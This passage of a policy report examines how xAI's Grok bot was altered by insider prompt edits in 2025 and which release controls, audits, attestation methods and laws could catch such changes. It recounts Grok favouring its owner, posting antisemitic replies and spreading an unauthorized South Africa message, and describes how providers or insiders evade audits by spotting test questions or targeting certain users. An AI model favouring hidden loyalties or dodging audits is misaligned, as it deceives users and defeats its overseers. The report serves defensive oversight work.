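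Finke and Casper leave open whether developers intended the favoritism, caused it by accident or produced models with a goal nobody chose. Under Kwon and colleagues' definition, only intended favoritism would be a secret loyalty. All three could produce the same answers, so outsiders testing those answers can detect the favoritism but can't tell whether anyone at the company wanted it.

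## Controls on insider changes to a deployed model

Suppose an engineer wants the @grok bot to be more careful with numbers and proposes adding "Name the source of the statistic" to its prompt. A company with strong release controls would require a second person's approval, keep a signed record, test the assembled prompt, try the line on a small share of traffic, monitor the replies and be ready to undo the change. These controls are common in software engineering, but they would have affected xAI's three episodes very differently, and each control depends on how the people in charge behave.

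### Before the line reaches everyone

When an engineer submits a prompt change, the repository blocks its release until a second person approves it. The block works only if the live bot takes its instructions solely from the repository, so that nobody can paste text into a settings page instead. In February it would have stopped an employee from editing the live prompt without a second person's approval, but it wouldn't have helped if the reviewer had missed the problem. In May, according to xAI, someone got around an existing review process, so a block that no single person could override would probably have prevented the edit. In July a reviewer could easily have approved the code update without realizing that it would bring back old instructions. Enforced approval also depends on the reviewer being free to refuse, which isn't the case if the owner wants the change.

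The engineer and the reviewer each sign the change with a private key, a secret code that only its owner holds. The system then adds the change to a log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short code computed from the entry's text. The hash changes if anyone alters a single character, so an insider can't quietly rewrite an old entry. In guidance on software supply chains, a record of where software came from is called its provenance.

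A signed log wouldn't have blocked any of the three changes, though it might have deterred the person behind the May edit. On 8 July it could have helped staff find the faulty update faster by giving them a short list of recent changes to check. But a signature shows only which key was used, so an employee who types in what a manager has dictated will appear as the author. The log is useful only if management wants to know who made a change and keeps the log where the people who make changes can't edit it.

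Next, a program assembles the full text the model would receive for each of several hundred saved threads, once with the old version and once with the new. It lists every difference between the two texts, runs both through the model and compares the answers. The test shows that the engineer's line now leads the model to invent a statistic, so that it can name a source, when a user asks whether a baseball team will win. The engineer changes the line to "If you cite a statistic, name its source."

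This would have been the best defense in July. The comparison would have shown the eleven retired lines before the model wrote any answers, provided that the test ran the same upstream code with the same settings as the live bot. In May, a few test questions about baseball or television would have exposed the change. The February line would also have appeared in the comparison, but the answers would have looked normal unless the test included a question about Musk or Trump and misinformation. The results also depend on who chooses the questions and decides which answers count as failures. If management is happy with answers that flatter the owner, those answers will pass.

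The corrected line then goes to 1% of threads. At the rate estimated for late August 2025, about 26,000 replies an hour, the new version would write about 260 an hour. If xAI had kept the July update to 1% of threads for all 16 hours, the bot would have posted about 4,200 replies under the retired instructions instead of about 416,000. Such a trial is harder to contain with a public bot, because users can quote its replies in other threads, where the old version will read them.

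A small release would have done little about the February line, which affected only a few questions. It could have kept the line in place longer, because fewer users would have seen it and others could not have reproduced what they saw. A manager hurrying to fix an embarrassing answer, as xAI was that week, may also not want to wait for a trial.

### How many replies staff have to read

Monitoring is supposed to catch problems that the tests missed. If a change affects a share *p* of replies and staff read *n* replies chosen at random, the probability that none of them is affected is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability of seeing at least one affected reply is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

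If the change affects 5% of replies, a person who reads 59 replies has a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected reply. The table is based on the assumptions that one person reads 200 replies an hour and that the 1% release produces 260.

| Share of replies affected | Replies needed for a 95% chance | Time for one person to read them | Time for a 1% release to produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 18 minutes | 14 minutes |
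| 1% | 299 | 1.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 150 hours | 115 hours |

The last column shows roughly how long a trial should run. A company that releases a change to everyone after an hour will catch a crude fault but probably miss one that affects one reply in 1,000. To catch rarer faults, it needs software to read the replies, or a larger trial.

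The formula assumes that the sample is random, that *p* stays constant and that the reader recognizes every affected reply. Real traffic often breaks these assumptions. Hateful replies in July depended partly on what users had written, so they would have clustered in hostile threads, and reading 59 replies from one thread would reveal little about other threads. The share of hateful replies may also have been lower overnight than during the day. If a reader recognizes only half of the affected replies, *p* is effectively halved, so if 0.1% of replies are affected, the sample needed rises from 2,995 replies to 5,990.

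The May replies were obviously abnormal. If the edit affected 5% of replies, which is only a guess, one person who started reading replies at 3:15 AM would probably have seen an example before 4 AM. The effect of the February line was harder to notice because a reader could easily mistake it for a poor search.

To catch an edit like February's, staff would do better to ask the live assistant the same sensitive questions every hour and compare the answers with the previous day's. If an edit changed nearly every answer to one question, staff would notice after asking it a few times. However, someone would have to think of that question beforehand and be willing to include questions about the company's owner.

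### Undoing the change

If the replies look wrong, staff restore the previous version. They have to restore the code and settings as well as the prompt file. On 8 July, restoring only an older prompt file would have removed the "politically incorrect" line but left the retired instructions in place. If staff had restored the whole previous release when they first saw bad replies that morning, they could have ended the episode at least three hours earlier, without shutting down the bot or first finding the cause. Rollback would have added little in February, since xAI removed the line soon after users exposed it. Whether it would have helped in May can't be determined, because xAI never said when it noticed the problem or removed the edit.

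A quick rollback depends on an employee who is allowed to reverse a change without asking the person who wanted it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies a similar idea to senior staff. Under its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one accepted arrangement is to have risk monitored by an executive who doesn't also run research or products.

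These controls serve both security, which means keeping attackers out, and safety, which means keeping the model from doing harm, though companies often treat the two as separate. An attacker with a stolen password, a careless engineer and a disloyal one all need a way to get text into the live bot without anyone else checking it. A company can close that route without knowing the person's motive, which is still unknown in the May episode.

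The three cases differ more once somebody inspects the text. Tests will often reveal a careless engineer's mistake. A disloyal engineer can write a line that affects only one name or one town, run the tests on it in advance and ask a friendly colleague to approve it. The second approval would stop an attacker who had stolen one password, but an attacker with two could get past it.

Security guidance for AI companies focuses on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than on its prompt. The EU code's definition of insider threats includes senior management, disgruntled employees and AI models themselves. Its specific measures against insiders include background checks for people who might gain access to unreleased weights and checks for tampering with training data, but not a second approval for prompt edits. The code cites *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report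 by the research organization RAND, as an example of useful guidance. Restricting access and watching for unusual activity help against both weight theft and unauthorized prompt edits. But an insider can change the bot by adding one sentence to its prompt, without having to move an enormous file out of the company as a weight thief would.

### Testing a model from outside

Outsiders usually can't see whether a company has such controls, but they can test the product. Researchers designed most of the available tests to catch API providers that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one a customer paid for. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one such test. The tester sends each question once to the provider and several times to a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the provider's answer among the trusted ones. If both are the same model, the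 provider's answers should be spread evenly across the ranking, so if they cluster near one end, the provider is probably running something else.

Honest providers complicate such tests because they run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for answers that would be unusual for the claimed model at any temperature. An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges and a few minutes of computing. The method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a provider sent 10% of requests to another model, the audit caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. Two independent audits, each with a 69% catch rate, would catch it about 90% of the time, but daily audits could also raise up to 25 false alarms a year.

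Both methods need a copy of the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them when a company keeps the weights private. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *KBF* by asking models about facts at the edge of their knowledge. A model tends to repeat its wrong answers to such questions, and other models make different mistakes, so a tester can record the answers once and check later whether they have changed. Across 16 services, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, with no false alarms in 16 control tests. In audits of 28 services on six platforms, it flagged seven as inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. Even for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, an audit cost about $0.67 once the reference answers were on file.

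A test like this might have shown whether the @grok bot was already running Grok 4 on 8 July 2025, as Walls suspected. It would have required earlier answers from Grok 3 for comparison, and because the bot searches before it replies, the search results could have hidden the model's typical mistakes. The test would probably have missed the February edit, because an instruction to ignore certain sources doesn't change which obscure facts a model has learned.

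The statistical test in *Don't Change My View*, which compares answers given under two prompts, is better suited to such an edit. It adapts Prompt Detective, a method by Levin and colleagues. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each prompt and measures how similar the two averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups, measuring again each time. If only three of 1,000 shuffles produce groups as different as the real ones, the prompts probably differ.

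*You've Changed* (2025) uses simpler features, such as word counts and the share of words longer than six letters. Its method also needs only text collected over time. It can detect a subtle instruction that someone has slipped into the input, but the paper mostly leaves chat models for later work. The method might have flagged the May replies because of a sudden rise in average length, but it probably would not have flagged the February ones.

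A company that knows about an audit can try to defeat it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognize test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or randomly mix two models' answers to make the substitution harder to detect. An insider could similarly evade an audit by writing an instruction that applies only to certain users. Routine updates can also trigger the tests, and outsiders couldn't distinguish them from unauthorized changes unless the company published the dates of its updates.

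### Tying the published prompt to the running bot

Attestation could give outsiders more direct evidence of what code and data a system is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects a program even from the people who administer the machine. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the chip computes a hash of the code and data it loads and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user's software can check the signature and compare the hash with the expected one.

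For Grok, xAI would publish the prompt and the code that assembles it, in a form that lets anyone build exactly the same program. Outsiders would build it and compute its hash. If the live system reported the same hash, they would know it had started with that code and prompt, without relying on xAI to copy the right file to GitHub.

Outsiders would still have to read the code, because attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts it. The update on the night of 7 July 2025 would have produced a new hash, which would have shown outsiders that something had changed. If xAI had published the updated code at the same time, the hashes would have matched again, and someone would still have had to notice the retired lines in it.

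Instructions that arrive after the program has started are a bigger problem. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that ordinary attestation certifies the installed software but not what the device computes afterwards. If the program fetches part of its prompt from a database, an insider can change the database without changing the hash.

xAI could deal with this by having the protected program sign a hash of its instructions for every reply. But the code that adds instructions would have to run inside the protected environment too. If upstream code outside it combined xAI's instructions with users' posts and passed everything on as one block of text, the program couldn't tell which lines had come from the company. Readers on X also have no direct connection to xAI's servers, so X would need to display the evidence next to each reply.

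*FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that attestation also requires a user to trust the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Attestation works only on particular graphics chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove mathematically that it ran a particular calculation, without revealing the model or depending on a chipmaker. The most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* cites takes about 71 to 93 times as long per chip to produce a proof as an eight-chip server takes to read the same input. Such systems also prove the result for a simplified, whole-number version of the model, whose answers can differ from the real model's. They would be far too slow and awkward for a bot that answers thousands of posts an hour.

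Signed receipts take much less work to add. *AEX* (2026) proposes that an API sign a record of the request and the answer, a method that works with existing services. A receipt would stop xAI from later denying that Grok had written a post, and it would have been useful after many of the May replies disappeared. It wouldn't prove which prompt produced the reply, because xAI signs the receipt itself.

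*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate AI systems in use, found that the main cloud companies already sell trusted execution environments for general computing. Google's and Amazon's services for running AI models didn't offer them to customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such feature. The survey rates the technology as "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required them to use it to prove which model produced an answer. To prove which prompt was used, a company would also have to publish the code that assembles the prompt or submit it for audit.

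### What the law requires in late 2026

As of November 2026, neither the EU code nor the laws of California and New York make a system prompt change reportable in itself. They mainly require a report when serious harm follows. The two state laws mention tampering only in relation to the model's weights.

California's SB 53, which has been in force since January, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds:

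- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The law defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, which excludes a prompt. None of the three Grok episodes would have qualified. Even an employee who secretly retrained the model would trigger the first category only if someone died or was hurt. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

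A prompt edit could still lead to a reportable incident. If an employee deleted Grok's instruction to refuse questions about biological weapons, and a user then built such a weapon with Grok's expert help and killed more than 50 people, xAI would have to report the harm. xAI presumably wouldn't have to report the edit if a colleague restored the instruction before any harm occurred.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four categories and the same definition of a weight, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine, or have good reason to believe, that it has occurred. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that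 the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later.

An earlier Senate draft of New York's law, S. 6953-A, came closer to covering insider changes. It counted the critical failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model" as a safety incident, but only with evidence of an increased risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In the May episode, someone got around such a control. xAI could have argued that a line about South Africa created no such risk, and a regulator could have replied that the same person might have removed a safeguard the same way. The final law doesn't include the provision.

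The EU's rules depend less on which part of the system someone changed. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes its safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories agree to report "serious incidents", which the EU's AI Act defines, by deadlines that depend on the harm. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

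The July replies might qualify under fundamental rights because Grok attacked people for being Jewish, but regulators would have to decide whether posts on a social network broke a rule protecting those rights. The February line almost certainly wouldn't qualify. A prompt edit also seems unlikely to count as a cybersecurity breach, because the code covers breaches that a model contributes to, such as a cyberattack, and here the employee would be changing the model's instructions.

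If an incident did qualify, the EU report would be more informative than anything xAI published about the May incident. The developer has to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including the inputs to the model and any way someone got around its safeguards. On request, it must also give the EU's AI Office a description of how the software around the model fits together, which could cover upstream code. Without that description, the office would depend mainly on the developer's report on the model. For its most capable models, the developer has to update the model report at least every six months, or sooner if a change undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, but this is still too slow to catch a line that was live for 16 hours.

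Companies could make their own controls enforceable under the state laws by writing them into the safety frameworks that California and New York require large developers to publish and follow. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists New York's penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. xAI's framework already lists system prompts among Grok's safeguards. If it also required a second person to approve any change to the prompt or the code that assembles it, an unapproved edit like the one in May could be a violation even if nobody was hurt.
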